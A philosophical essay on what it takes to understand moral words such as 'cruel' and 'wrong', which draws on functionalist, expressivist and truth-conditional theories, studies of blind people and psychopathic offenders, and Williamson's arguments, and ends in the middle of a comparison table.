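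It would not help him if the whole village were as blind to animals as he is. The villagers would then be rather like English speakers in 1750. They would apply "cruel" to mockery, torture and neglect, and if the best moral theory treated beating a dog for amusement as the same kind of thing, their word would apply to that too, even if none of them had noticed. Boyd's own theory might not support this result, because the goods he thinks regulate moral language are *human* goods. The dog's pain would count only through its effects on people, for example if men who beat dogs became more likely to beat their children. But he offers the theory as a worked example, and says that defenders of other moral views could use the same account of reference. One of those views could include the needs of animals.

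Even if the neighbours showed that "cruel" applies to the beating, the farmer might still wonder why Hobbs should stop. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that somebody who knew everything about what our words pick out could still face the question of what to do. But the farmer's failure to see a reason to stop Hobbs doesn't narrow the meaning of his word. Unless he makes clear that he is using "cruel" in his own sense, externalists should say that he means what his neighbours mean and is mistaken about the dog.

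## Understanding as grasp of a word's role in reasoning and action

When the farmer calls the father cruel for mocking his son's stammer, he also thinks the father should stop, feels angry with him, and would be ashamed to do the same. For McDowell and Boyd, reactions like these help people tell what is cruel or bad. Conceptual-role accounts give these reactions a more direct role in understanding, because on these accounts understanding the word partly consists in connecting it with such reactions.

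Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit think understanding a moral word requires mastering a whole network of connections, including some to particular kinds of act. R. M. Hare, Allan Gibbard and Ralph Wedgwood think a connection with deciding what to do is the core of understanding, at least for thin words such as "ought".

### A network of commonplaces

Functionalists about the mind think that "pain" means, roughly, whatever state is usually caused by injuries and makes people wince and try to get away. Jackson and Pettit (2023) treat moral words the same way in *Moral Functionalism*. They think these words get their meanings from what they call folk morality, a theory that ordinary people already hold. Its claims include input clauses, which go from non-moral descriptions to moral ones, such as "Killing is typically wrong". Internal role clauses connect moral words with each other, as in "What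 is best is always permissible". Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. For example, people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

Learning a moral word means mastering clauses of all three kinds. Jackson and Pettit think parents will recognise this, since they teach their children by pointing out examples of good and bad behaviour, showing how to argue about them, and making clear what a child who has done wrong should do next.

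Three commonplaces are enough to show how such a network could give "cruel" and "wrong" their meanings:

1. Tormenting a prisoner for amusement is cruel.
2. Cruel acts are wrong.
3. People who believe that an act is wrong tend not to do it.

The method is one that philosophers of science developed for defining several theoretical terms at once. We first replace each moral word with a variable, using *x* for cruelty and *y* for wrongness:

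1. Tormenting a prisoner for amusement has *x*.
2. Acts that have *x* have *y*.
3. People who believe that an act has *y* tend not to do it.

We can then define cruelty by its place in the network:

> An act is cruel if and only if there are properties *x* and *y* such that the act has *x*, and *x* and *y* make sentences 1 to 3 true.

No moral word appears after "if and only if". Someone with no word for cruelty in any language could therefore learn something from this definition, but not from the Davidsonian axiom for "cruel".

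We find out what the two words refer to by looking for properties that make all three sentences true. Suppose *x* is the property of being done to a prisoner, and *y* is the property of doing more harm than good. The first sentence is true, but the second is false, because bringing a prisoner his dinner does him no harm. Now suppose *x* is causing suffering for amusement, and *y* is being done by somebody. The first two sentences are true, but the third is false, since nobody avoids an act because somebody would be doing it. If *x* is causing suffering for amusement and *y* is doing more harm than good, all three sentences are at least roughly true.

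However, they are just as true if *x* is causing suffering *to people* for amusement. Van Roojen (1995), in *Moral Functionalism And Moral Motivation*, a review of an earlier paper by Jackson and Pettit, raises the more general worry that more than one set of properties might fit the network. Adding the commonplace "Beating a dog for amusement is cruel" would rule out the narrower property, but the farmer does not accept that commonplace.

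The first sentence in the network concerns a kind of case, so mastering the network involves some recognition. A speaker who could not see that tormenting a prisoner was cruel would be missing part of what gives the word its meaning. But folk morality contains many clauses, most of them hedged with "typically" or "often", and someone could presumably get a few wrong and still have mastered the whole fairly well. The requirement is therefore close to the one about central cases, except that a speaker must also know what follows from calling something cruel.

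She need not be able to state any of the clauses. According to van Roojen, Jackson and Pettit allow two ways of believing that an option is right. A person can work through the analysis explicitly, or simply be disposed to reason and choose as it implies, for example by treating similar cases alike and preferring the option she thinks right. The second way brings some motivation, but the first might not.

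### What if people dispute the commonplaces?

Even the toy network is open to dispute. Someone who thinks it right to play a cruel trick on a torturer to free his prisoners would reject the second sentence. People often disagree about real moral commonplaces, yet they seem to mean the same thing by "wrong". If one person holds that intentional killing is wrong except in self-defence, and another makes an exception for mercy killing, neither seems to be misusing the word. This suggests that the meaning of "wrong" is distinct from the network's clauses.

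Jackson and Pettit give an optimistic reply and a pessimistic one. The optimistic reply is that people will largely agree once they have thought things through. Present folk morality contains inconsistencies and some attitudes that we ought to drop. Jackson and Pettit call the theory that people would converge on after correcting these faults "mature folk morality", and they hold that it fixes the meanings of moral words. They also allow a moral word to refer to a property that fits the network nearly enough. Similarly, when physicists discovered that atoms could be split, the sensible response was to stop insisting that atoms were indivisible, not to conclude that there were no atoms.

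The pessimistic reply is that people may never converge on a single mature morality, and there may be several, each consistent and all similar. Speakers who hold different ones would then not mean exactly the same thing by "wrong". They could still have real disagreements about many questions, but some of their disputes would be merely verbal. Jackson and Pettit admit that this is a drawback. They add that any theory of moral language has to allow that two people might mean different things by "right", since we have to find out what people mean by their words.

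Jackson and Pettit think that speakers' intention to use the word as others do could not give them a shared meaning. A man who knows little about boxing may hear that John Doe lost on a TKO and agree, because he trusts those who know the sport. But he still has to ask what a TKO is, and he would have no reason to ask if he already gave the term the meaning boxing fans give it. Burge would reply that the man can mean what the fans mean and still understand the term badly. That description seems more natural, but it separates what a man's word means from how well he understands it, and Jackson and Pettit want mastery of the clauses to explain both.

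Jackson and Pettit's main argument for moral functionalism is that it makes sense of how philosophers argue. Critics of utilitarianism say that it permits punishing the innocent, that it demands too much, and that nobody could live by it. These complaints concern input, internal role and output clauses respectively. Jackson and Pettit think nothing would remain to argue about if utilitarians could answer them all. This is a good description of the debate, but it doesn't show that the clauses give "wrong" its meaning. Philosophers would argue the same way if the clauses were just their best evidence about which acts are wrong.

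The optimistic reply also makes competence harder to describe. Nobody knows exactly what mature folk morality contains, so nobody has mastered it yet. A person who understands "cruel" today must have roughly mastered the present clauses, and presumably has some willingness to revise them for good reasons.

### Prescribing and planning

Hare required far less agreement than this. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he argued that the main function of "good" is to commend and that of "ought" is to prescribe. Someone can understand "This is a good chisel" without knowing what makes a chisel good, because he knows the speaker is commending it. The standards for chisels and people differ, but "good" commends in both cases. A man who sincerely accepts that he ought to apologise, in the full evaluative sense, accepts an instruction to himself and will apologise if he is able to. He must also prescribe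 the same for anyone in a relevantly similar position. Hare's story of a missionary and cannibals who call very different people good relies on the distinction between what a word does and what it applies to.

Gibbard replaced instructions with plans. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he holds that to conclude that one ought to do something is to settle on a plan to do it. Plans can cover situations a person will never be in, so a shopkeeper can have a view about what the captain of a sinking ship ought to do. To judge that an act was morally wrong is, roughly, to judge that guilt and blame are warranted, and a person makes this judgement by planning to feel them about such acts. Gibbard's theory is a form of expressivism because it explains moral statements primarily by the attitudes or plans they express, rather than by properties they describe.

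Two people who plan differently for the same situation disagree, even if they agree about all the facts. Schroeder (2022) explains in *Convergence in Plan* that nothing ultimately decides between two such plans except the people who make them. This helps explain how competent speakers can disagree deeply about moral questions without either of them misunderstanding the words they use.

A hypothetical clerk thinks it is wrong to whistle, to eat in company or to comfort a crying child, but sees nothing wrong with fraud or torture. He walks past crying children although it pains him. He feels guilty for days after he catches himself whistling, and he blames his neighbours for their dinner parties. Almost all his verdicts are false. But "wrong" guides his decisions and feelings much as it guides other people's, so on Hare's and Gibbard's accounts he understands it. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would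 say that he isn't thinking about morality, because he rejects truths that mark its boundaries.

An example from Eklund's *Normative Concepts* is nearly the reverse. Some Martians notice that humans use the word "right", and they introduce their own word, "thgir", for whatever property "right" stands for. "Thgir" therefore applies to all and only right acts, but the Martians take a purely clinical interest in which acts are thgir and never use the word to recommend anything. The word does not seem to express a moral concept, and Eklund thinks this is because it lacks the right sort of role in deliberation and action. A Martian might learn to apply "thgir" perfectly and still understand less of what people mean by "right" than the clerk understands of "wrong".

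Another of Eklund's examples could help a critic of these accounts. Most people like kittens, so telling someone that an animal is a kitten often serves to recommend it, but recommending is not part of what "kitten" means. Similarly, "wrong" may discourage people only because most of them want to avoid doing wrong. Väyrynen (2022) points out in *Practical Commitment in Normative Discourse* that moral philosophers usually assume, and rarely defend, the view that thin words have a practical role because of their meaning. If this view is false, an amoralist who makes moral judgements and doesn't care about them may understand the words perfectly well.

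Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, mentions a difference that favours a closer link between moral words and action. A rational person can reply "So what?" on hearing that an act would be unpleasant, but it is harder to see how he could be just as indifferent if he accepted that it would be wrong.

### Wedgwood's rule

Wedgwood (2001), in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms*, agrees that moral words get their meaning from their role in practical reasoning, but thinks that they also stand for real properties and relations. He argues that a word's role is enough to determine which property or relation it stands for. The same idea is familiar from logic. Someone who understands "and" infers "It is raining" from "It is raining and it is cold", and infers the longer sentence from its two halves taken together. From these inferences we can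 work out, without having to recognise instances of "and", that a sentence with "and" is true exactly when both halves are.

Wedgwood's moral example is the thought that one act is, all things considered, a better thing for me to do now than another. As Sinclair sets it out, the account works as follows:

1. The basic rule for this concept is that, if I accept that act A is better than act B, I am committed to intending to do A rather than B, if I do either.
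2. The concept stands for whatever relation makes this rule work properly. If A really stands in that relation to B, the intention must be correct, and the opposite intention must be a mistake.
3. The intention must also be correct only when A stands in that relation to B.
4. So the concept stands for the relation that holds between A and B exactly when it is correct to prefer A and a mistake to prefer B.

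"Committed" here means that if it is rational to accept the thought, it is rational to have the intention. A man who thinks he had better apologise but doesn't intend to breaks the rule on that occasion. He can still possess the concept, because mastering it requires only a general disposition to follow the rule. Wedgwood's account is less strict than Hare's in this respect. It also allows that someone could have the concept and misjudge almost every case, nearly always thinking the worse act is better and forming his intentions accordingly.

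### Whether a practical role is too thin

Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, object that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little". Suppose a man tosses a coin to decide which of two acts is "better", and always forms the intention to do the act he calls better. He performs the last step of practical reasoning very well, but nothing about the acts affects what he says. It is hard to see why his word should stand for any relation between acts, let alone the relation of being better than.

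Sinclair considers a reply on Wedgwood's behalf, that there may be independent reasons to think moral concepts stand for real properties, so their practical role only has to determine which ones. Sinclair thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the role fixes the reference by itself, the coin-tosser remains a problem, because people who understand a word for a real property are normally sensitive to something in the world. If something else helps to fix the reference, two concepts could have the same role even though only one stands for a real property. Sinclair finds it implausible that mastering one would then be no different from mastering the other, although they would contribute differently to the truth of what people thought. The comparison with "and" does not help Wedgwood much either, since few philosophers think that "and" stands for a property of things in the world.

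Wedgwood's account also explains what "better" stands for in terms of correct preferences. Even if the account is true, someone who wants to know whether the clerk should comfort a child must still find out which preference is correct. Wedgwood may not mind this, since he is explaining the concept and not giving moral advice.

Sinclair concludes that conceptual-role theorists should stop claiming that moral concepts stand for robust properties, which would bring them close to expressivism. We can still say that "wrong" is true of wrong acts, but only in the undemanding sense in which any predicate is true of the things it applies to. The practical role then has less to explain, so the objection that it is too thin is much weaker. An expressivist can still call the clerk's verdicts false, but in doing so she makes a moral judgement of her own, for instance that there is nothing wrong with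 comforting a crying child.

This reply works less well for thick words. Calling an act "cruel", "cowardly" or "unfair" discourages people from doing it, so a practical role that general cannot distinguish the three words. Hare accepted that for some words, such as "industrious", the descriptive meaning is more firmly fixed than the evaluative meaning. If "cruel" is similar, a man who applied it only to people who whistled would not understand it, however guilty he felt about his own whistling.

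### What the farmer does with the word

The farmer has mastered most of the network around "cruel". He knows that tormenting a prisoner is cruel and that this counts against doing it, and he acts accordingly, but he is missing some input clauses about animals. In a footnote, Jackson and Pettit say that competent speakers can disagree about which substances are poisonous, but only if they agree about what it takes to be poisonous. The farmer knows as well as anyone what Hobbs did and that it hurt the dog, so he and his neighbours seem to disagree about what it takes to be cruel, and if we consider only their present opinions, he means something slightly different from them.

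According to the optimistic reply, what people mean by a moral word depends on the opinions they would reach after reflection. If these include concern for animals, and the farmer would come to share them, he already means by "cruel" what his neighbours mean and is mistaken about the dog. If he would never share them, he means something similar but not identical. He would still really disagree with his neighbours about fathers and prisoners, but their disagreement about the dog might be verbal.

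Hare and Gibbard give more weight to the fact that "cruel" guides the farmer's decisions. He reproaches the father and would stop himself from mocking the boy, so he understands the practical side of the word. Its descriptive meaning may be narrower for him than for his neighbours, but their quarrel about the dog is not merely verbal. If they stopped using "cruel" and asked whether Hobbs ought to leave the dog alone, they would still disagree, because the neighbours plan to interfere when someone beats a dog for fun and to blame him for it, while the farmer plans to do neither. Hare and Gibbard would have more reason to doubt his grasp of the word if he had called the father cruel and then cheerfully joined in the mockery.

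## Speakers who cannot apply a moral word, or apply it wrongly

A man who calls the mockery cruel and then cheerfully joins in may be an amoralist, someone who seems to make moral judgements but doesn't care about them. David Brink, a moral realist, argued in the 1980s that such people are possible, and that judging an act wrong therefore doesn't guarantee any motive to avoid it. Hare's reply to such examples was that when the amoralist says "That's wrong", he uses the word in inverted commas and only reports what other people call wrong, as the anthropologist might with "blasphemous". Brink thought this did not take the amoralist seriously enough, because an amoralist might think that everyone else is mistaken about what is wrong, and then he can hardly be reporting their opinion.

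In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith defends a weaker link than Hare's, on which someone who judges it right to do something either has a motive to do it or is practically irrational. This allows for a depressed woman who knows she ought to ring her mother but can't bring herself to want to. According to *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, a number of philosophers now restrict the link similarly, because people with apathy, depression or exhaustion seem able to make moral judgements that don't move them. But an amoralist may be in good health, and Smith says that such a person tries to make moral judgements and fails.

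### A blind man with a colour detector

Smith supports this with a comparison. Suppose a man blind from birth has always worn a machine that lets him feel, through his skin, what colour a surface is. He calls ripe tomatoes red and limes green, and he may be right more often than people who can see. Some philosophers would say that he has mastered colour words, while others would say that he hasn't, because mastery requires being able to have the right visual experiences in the right conditions.

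Smith argues only that the man's reliability can't settle the dispute with the stricter philosophers, who already accept that he is reliable but deny that this is enough for mastery. In the same way, we can't show that the amoralist has mastered "wrong" just by pointing out that he applies it correctly, because those who deny his mastery think it also requires a connection with motivation.

Those who think the blind man understands colour words can point to his conversations with sighted people. If he says the car that hit the cyclist was red and another witness says it was green, they contradict each other. If his machine breaks and he calls a lime red, he will take it back when he learns of the mistake. It seems more natural to say that he knows what "red" means but not what red looks like. A stricter philosopher could grant that he talks about red and still deny that he fully understands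 the word, much as Burge does with the arthritis patient.

Smith's comparison also fits only amoralists who have never cared about morality. A woman who loses her sight at forty still understands "red". Similarly, a man who loses all interest in morality at forty still remembers what it was like to care about it.

Smith has another argument that doesn't rely on the comparison. When somebody persuades a good woman that she ought to vote for a different party, she usually comes to want to vote for it. Smith thinks that philosophers who deny a built-in link between judgement and motivation have to explain this by a general desire to do whatever is right. A person who helped her friends only because of that desire would, he says, be making a fetish of morality, since good people care about their friends directly. But many people sometimes act from a general wish to do right, especially when they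 aren't sure what is right. And even if Smith has described good people correctly, he would need a further argument to show that someone without their motives doesn't understand the moral words they use.

### What people born blind know about colour

Blind people without such a machine cannot recognise colours at all, so they are a better test of whether understanding a word requires some ability to recognise when it applies. *Aligning sensations* quotes John Locke's story of a studious blind man who boasted that he had finally learnt what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought that anyone who tried to learn such a word from definitions would do no better.

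Marina Bedny, a cognitive neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, has tested this idea with several colleagues, and *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) reports three of their experiments. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, says that 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people took part. The blind participants did worse on simple facts about the colours of things. Asked for a common colour of bananas, only half of them said yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted participants. But both groups expected two strawberries, or two stop signs, to be the same colour, and both thought this less likely of two books.

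Blind and sighted participants also made similar judgements about the colours of imaginary objects. They imagined discovering a remote island where people used green gems for power and yellow devices to spray chemicals around the home, then guessed whether the next object of each kind would be the same colour as the first. The two groups gave similar explanations for the colours of real objects too. For objects such as stop signs, whose colour serves a purpose, about half of each group said that the colour was a convention, and about a quarter said that it made the object easier to see.

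Bedny thinks these results reverse a view that goes back to Locke, on which a blind person can learn isolated facts, such as that tomatoes are red, but misses any deeper understanding. She says in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that talking to people conveys in-depth understanding better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts.

In a 2025 follow-up, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues studied how blind people work out what they have never seen. They asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. For half of the objects, having many colours helps the object do its job. For instance, a fairy-tale book is colourful because children like it, but an instruction manual needn't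 be. The blind participants' estimates correlated at 0.59 with the average estimates of 40 of the sighted people, where 1 is perfect agreement. The other 19 sighted people's estimates correlated with the same average at 0.72. One blind participant explained that colours "grab a kid's attention".

Hauptman and colleagues gave the same task to a version of the language model GPT-4 trained only on text. Its estimates correlated with those of both groups at about 0.5. A person can therefore get fairly good answers from language alone, and the answers by themselves don't show how she got them. The blind participants' explanations are better evidence that they were thinking about what the makers wanted.

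Blind people's knowledge of colour has limits. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* mentions an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables very accurately, but adds that they did not use colour when sorting the same things into groups. None of these experiments tested whether anybody knew what red looks like, so a philosopher who thinks "red" stands for a particular visual experience can accept every result and still agree with Locke.

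However, it is hard to maintain that someone who can explain why stop signs are red doesn't understand the sentence "Stop signs are red". She can't pick out a red shirt from a pile, so she fails even the requirement to recognise central cases if each speaker has to meet it alone. She meets it if it is enough that others in her community can see. She might also meet the in-principle requirement, since she could learn to sort shirts with a machine like the one in Smith's example, or from a list of the wavelengths each shirt reflects.

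Her moral counterpart would be someone like Edith, a hypothetical villager who has never minded anyone's suffering. Edith knows that cruelty is bad, that cruel people often enjoy it, and that a cruel headmaster will have frightened pupils, but she can't tell whether a new act is cruel and has to ask. She is better off than the blind participants in that she can see and hear everything that happens to the victims and has been in pain herself. But she may be worse off in the help she could get. Smith's machine can detect colours because they match physical differences between surfaces well enough. If McDowell is right that cruel acts share no neutral pattern, nobody could build Edith a similar detector for cruelty, and the closest substitute would be watching a kind friend's face.

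### Whether psychopathic offenders can tell moral wrongs apart

Psychologists have looked for real people like the amoralist among those with psychopathy, a condition marked by a lack of guilt and empathy. The usual test asks about moral violations, such as hitting another child, and conventional ones, such as talking in class. Most people, including young children, say talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but hitting would still be wrong.

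In the mid-1990s, James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopathic and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. The psychopathic patients drew the distinction much less clearly. They tended to make the mistake of saying that the conventional violations would be wrong even without a rule, which made them look stricter than the other patients. Blair suggested that they may have been trying to show how much they had reformed.

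Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove this incentive in "Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?" (2012). They told participants in advance how many of the listed acts were moral violations, so that nobody could look good by condemning everything. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, as well as people outside prison. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, but some components of the score did, as did IQ. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

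This caution is appropriate, because failing to find a relationship among 109 people doesn't show that there is none, and the components that did predict performance may matter. But in 2018, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined the results of many studies of psychopathy and moral judgement, most of which used dilemmas or interviews about moral reasoning, and also found little relationship. The correlations were in the expected direction but were only about 0.1 to 0.2. If psychopathic people had no grasp of moral words, we would expect much larger differences.

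The sorting task still can't settle what these prisoners understand. A prisoner who knows how many moral violations to look for can do well by working out which acts other people condemn, as Hare thought an amoralist would. The acts on such lists are also fairly clear cases. McDowell would expect an outsider to start having trouble with new and unusual acts, and a short list of familiar ones is unlikely to reveal that trouble. The results do show that people can sort clear cases despite a great deal of indifference. This counts against the view that indifferent people would misapply the word "wrong", so a philosopher who thinks they don't understand it has to base that claim on their not caring.

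### A sincere defence of slavery

Other speakers can recognise when a moral word applies but make serious mistakes in applying it. In 1837, John C. Calhoun told the United States Senate that slavery in the Southern states was a positive good. He owned slaves and so had a motive to believe this, but suppose he was sincere. He had the moral vocabulary to attack the federal tariff of 1828 as unequal and oppressive, and he could follow the abolitionists' arguments well enough to answer them.

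It is hard to find a narrower meaning of "good" that would make his claim about slavery true. He can't have meant only that it was good for slaveholders, because he argued that it had improved the condition of the enslaved too. His opponents thought he was saying something false and terrible in the language they all spoke, not using "good" in a sense peculiar to South Carolina.

If this is right, a fluent speaker can get a plain case wrong after years of discussion. Some philosophers would still say that there are sentences nobody could understand and reject. In 1956, Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson compared two claims a man might make about his neighbour's three-year-old. If he says that the child understands Russell's Theory of Types, he is almost certainly wrong, but the child could prove him right by explaining it. If he says that the child is an adult, and means this literally, Grice and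 Strawson think we should conclude that he doesn't know what some of his words mean.

### Two people who reject "Every vixen is a vixen"

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson denies that understanding any sentence, even "Every vixen is a female fox", requires assenting to it. Wikforss (2010) explains in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?* that to assent here means to believe the sentence. On Williamson's view, even the man with the three-year-old neighbour may understand "adult". He might think that polluted local water slows development, and that many three-year-olds pretend to be eighteen so that they can vote. Those would be foolish beliefs about children, not about the word.

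Williamson then takes a sentence that looks impossible to reject, "Every vixen is a vixen". He imagines two people who reject it:

- Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" can be true only if there is at least one F. He has also spent too long on the internet and come to believe that there are no vixens. So he doesn't accept that every vixen is a vixen.
- Stephen thinks that "vixen" is vague, and that when an animal is a borderline case, "It is a vixen" is neither true nor false. He thinks the same gap infects "If it is a vixen, it is a vixen". So he doesn't accept that the general sentence is true.

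Both have a mistaken theory of logic, but they learnt the word "vixen" as everyone else did, and they can argue about it with their colleagues without confusion over its meaning. Williamson concludes that they fully understand the sentence. His argument extends to any other sentence, because someone could always have a theory that leads them to reject it while using its words normally elsewhere. Orthodoxy at many other points can make up for what he calls "unorthodoxy at one point", so no single sentence works as a test of understanding.

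Williamson uses a real case to answer the objection that Peter and Stephen understand their words only in part. The logician Vann McGee argued in 1985 that *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "If A, then B" and "A" to "B", sometimes fails. Before the 1980 American election, the Republican Ronald Reagan was well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, and John Anderson, another Republican, was a distant third. McGee thought people had good reason to believe that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. They also had good reason to believe that a Republican would win. But they had no reason to believe that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, since Carter almost certainly would have. Even if McGee is wrong, it would be absurd to tell an expert on conditionals that he has not yet learnt the word "if".

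### From "vixen" to "wrong"

Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, argues that moral words need no special treatment. He takes it as a default assumption that whatever theory of meaning works for other words will work for normative ones, among which he lists "cruel" as well as "wrong". The main evidence is that we can combine words of all kinds in one sentence. "Four good nurses helped" contains a number word, an evaluative word and a descriptive one, and a theory of meaning has to explain how the meaning of the whole depends on all three. The best-developed theories that do this are truth-conditional. They assign each predicate, including "good" as well as "nurse", the set of things it is true of in each possible world.

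Williamson accepts the result that Silk wanted to avoid. If torturing for fun is wrong in every possible world, then the state of affairs that torturing for fun is wrong is the same as the state of affairs that 7 is prime. He calls this strange but true, and believes the two sentences differ in how we think with them. "Furze" and "gorse" name the same shrub, but somebody could learn the words at different times of year and understand both without realising this. If moral words work in the same way, Calhoun could have known in detail what happened to an enslaved family, and understood the word "wrong", without realising that what happened was wrong.

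This view is about what moral sentences mean, and it doesn't by itself settle who understands them. But if "wrong" has an ordinary kind of meaning, there is less reason to think that understanding it requires assent to particular sentences, since understanding "vixen" doesn't. We can also imagine a moral counterpart to Peter who shares his view of "every" and thinks, as moral error theorists do, that nothing is wrong. She then has to reject "Every wrong act is wrong".

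Wikforss agrees that Peter and Stephen are competent, but she thinks Williamson goes too far when he denies any essential connection between understanding and belief, because his own examples seem to rely on one. We accept that Peter understands "vixen" after we hear about his logic and his time on the internet. Suppose instead that a woman denies that vixens are female foxes but has no theory and can't give any reason. Wikforss thinks we would not be tempted to call her competent. Williamson says that the background story only makes the speaker easier for us to follow, and that an untheoretical speaker with the same pattern of assent would be just as competent. Wikforss replies that, if so, it is hard to see why someone couldn't be unorthodox throughout and still understand.

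She illustrates this with an example from Burge, in which a speaker says that she drinks orangutans for breakfast. The speaker may work in a zoo and have horrible habits, or a quack may have sold her something he calls orangutan juice. But if no such story turns up, and she talks about squeezing them and keeping them in the fridge, it makes more sense to think that by "orangutan" she means orange juice. To mean orangutans, she doesn't have to hold any particular belief about them, but her beliefs overall must be reasonable on the assumption that she is talking about orangutans.

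This suits moral words better than a list of compulsory sentences would. The clerk who thinks whistling wrong and torture harmless makes a great many such judgments, and he has no explanation that makes sense of them. Calhoun's judgments are all too easy to explain. The farmer can't say why beating a dog isn't cruel, which counts against him a little, but we can think of plausible explanations for his view. Perhaps he grew up with people who thought of animals mainly as livestock. His mistake is also much smaller than the clerk's.

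Rattan and Wikforss, in *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*, separate three claims that Williamson's examples might threaten. On the strictest, anyone who understands a word at all must assent to certain truths about it. A weaker claim requires such assent only for full understanding. The weakest requires assent to no particular truths, only enough reasonable belief overall. They think Peter and Stephen refute the strictest claim but not the other two. They argue that even an expert like McGee might come to understand "if" more clearly by reflecting on it, in which case his present understanding is not yet full. This is probably the less persuasive half of their reply, since one can also say that he understands the word well but has a bad theory of it. The weakest claim doesn't depend on which description is right.

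### Whether the argument reaches recognition

Peter and Stephen reject general sentences. The recognitional account is about particular cases, but the same method works for those too. A woman who sees an ordinary vixen may refuse to call it one because she thinks it is a robot. Nobody would say that she doesn't understand "vixen". So for each case, a speaker could misjudge it and still understand the word.

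Even if a speaker can misjudge any single case and still understand the word "cruel", it doesn't follow that she could misjudge every case and still understand it. Williamson's argument therefore counts against the view that a competent speaker must recognise some particular act as cruel, but it leaves open whether she must recognise a fair number of cruel acts, whichever they are.

Peter's case doesn't bridge this gap. He thinks there are no vixens and so never calls anything a vixen, but he presumably knows what one would be like. He could find one in a picture book, and if he met one he could say that it was just the sort of animal people mean, while denying that it really was a vixen. He can still tell when the word would apply, even though he never applies it. An error theorist about morality is in the same position, since she can usually tell as well as anyone which acts would be wrong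 if anything were. Both cases show that understanding doesn't require correct verdicts. Edith, however, has lost the ability itself, or never had it, and nothing in Williamson's argument shows that she understands "cruel".

Williamson's own theory of how words get their meaning may even count against her. Rattan and Wikforss point to his principle of knowledge maximisation, according to which the right interpretation of a person is the one on which she knows the most. Williamson's example is Emanuel, who thinks he can read people's characters in their faces. He looks at a stranger called Celia and forms a series of beliefs about her, all false. By chance, they are all true of Elsie, whom he has never met. His beliefs are obviously about Celia, because she is the one he can see and know things about, even though more of them would be true if we interpreted them as being about Elsie.

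On this principle, people's judgements about which things are vixens, or which beliefs are knowledge, must be fairly reliable. If we extend it to morality, a community that could never tell cruel acts from others would know little about cruelty, so there would be little reason to think that its word "cruel" was about cruelty. That resembles the communal recognitional requirement, although Williamson reaches it by a different argument. An individual like Edith could still rely on her neighbours.

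### The moral fixed points

If any moral sentences are exceptions to Williamson's claim, they are probably the ones that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call moral fixed points. In their 2014 article, they argue that these are conceptual truths, which hold because of the nature of the concepts in them. Besides the examples about humiliation and slaughter, they include the claim that it is wrong, other things being equal, to break a promise somebody is relying on merely because keeping it is inconvenient.

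Requiring speakers to accept such truths rules out fewer people than one might expect, because these fixed points are general and hedged enough that people can accept them and still do dreadful things. Calhoun could have accepted every example. He would have agreed that one must not slaughter a fellow person for recreation, and he thought that slavery did the enslaved good. Even someone who denied that slaves were persons would be misapplying the principle rather than rejecting it.

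Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie reject the moral fixed points. Mackie thought that to call an act wrong is to say that a demand against it binds everyone, whatever they want, and he thought that no such demands exist. It follows that even slaughtering people for recreation isn't wrong, although he opposed it as much as anyone. Error theorists are central to Daan Evers and Bart Streumer's reply, "Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?" (2016). If Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right that the fixed points are conceptual truths, they say, error theorists have a defective grasp of moral concepts. But error theorists don't seem to have one, since Mackie wrote a good book about ethics and his critics never had to explain to him what "wrong" meant.

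An error theorist can also replace the fixed points with conditional claims, such as that *if* anything is wrong, slaughtering people for recreation is. Similarly, someone can understand "witch" perfectly well, and know that having magic powers is part of being one, without believing that anybody has them.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could answer that the comparison is unfair. They claim that the concept of wrongness guarantees that if an act is recreational slaughter, it is wrong, just as the concept of a vixen guarantees that if an animal is a vixen, it is female. They don't claim that the concept guarantees that any wrong acts exist. The disagreement with Mackie is then about what else the concept includes. If calling an act wrong implies that a demand binds everyone, the concept can't guarantee that slaughter is wrong unless it also guarantees that such demands exist, and it is difficult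 to see how a concept could do that. If the concept has no such implication, Mackie has misdescribed it. This would not show that he failed to understand the word, because a philosopher can misdescribe a concept that he uses perfectly well.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can keep much of their view if they adopt a distinction from Wikforss, who separates the claim that a sentence helps give a word its meaning from the claim that accepting the sentence is part of understanding the word. Vague words show the difference. Many philosophers think that nobody understands "cruel" unless she is inclined to accept that one extra minute in the snow can't turn a punishment that isn't cruel into one that is. But applied repeatedly, this principle implies that if one minute in the snow isn't cruel, three hours isn't either, so it must be false. If accepting a falsehood can be part of understanding a word, then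 a competent speaker might also fail to accept a conceptual truth. The fixed points could then be true because of the concepts in them, and Mackie could still understand them and disagree. Denying them would no longer prove that a speaker lacked competence, but it would still be some evidence of that, because it would be very hard to make sense of a speaker who denied several of them without a theory like Mackie's.

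### How the five positions describe these speakers

The table compares Edith, Calhoun and the amoralist, who sorts acts well but has never cared about any of them. Edith and the amoralist each lack something that most speakers have, while Calhoun has everything that most speakers have but uses it badly.

| Position | Edith | The amoralist | Calhoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-conditional | May understand | Understands | Understands and is mistaken |
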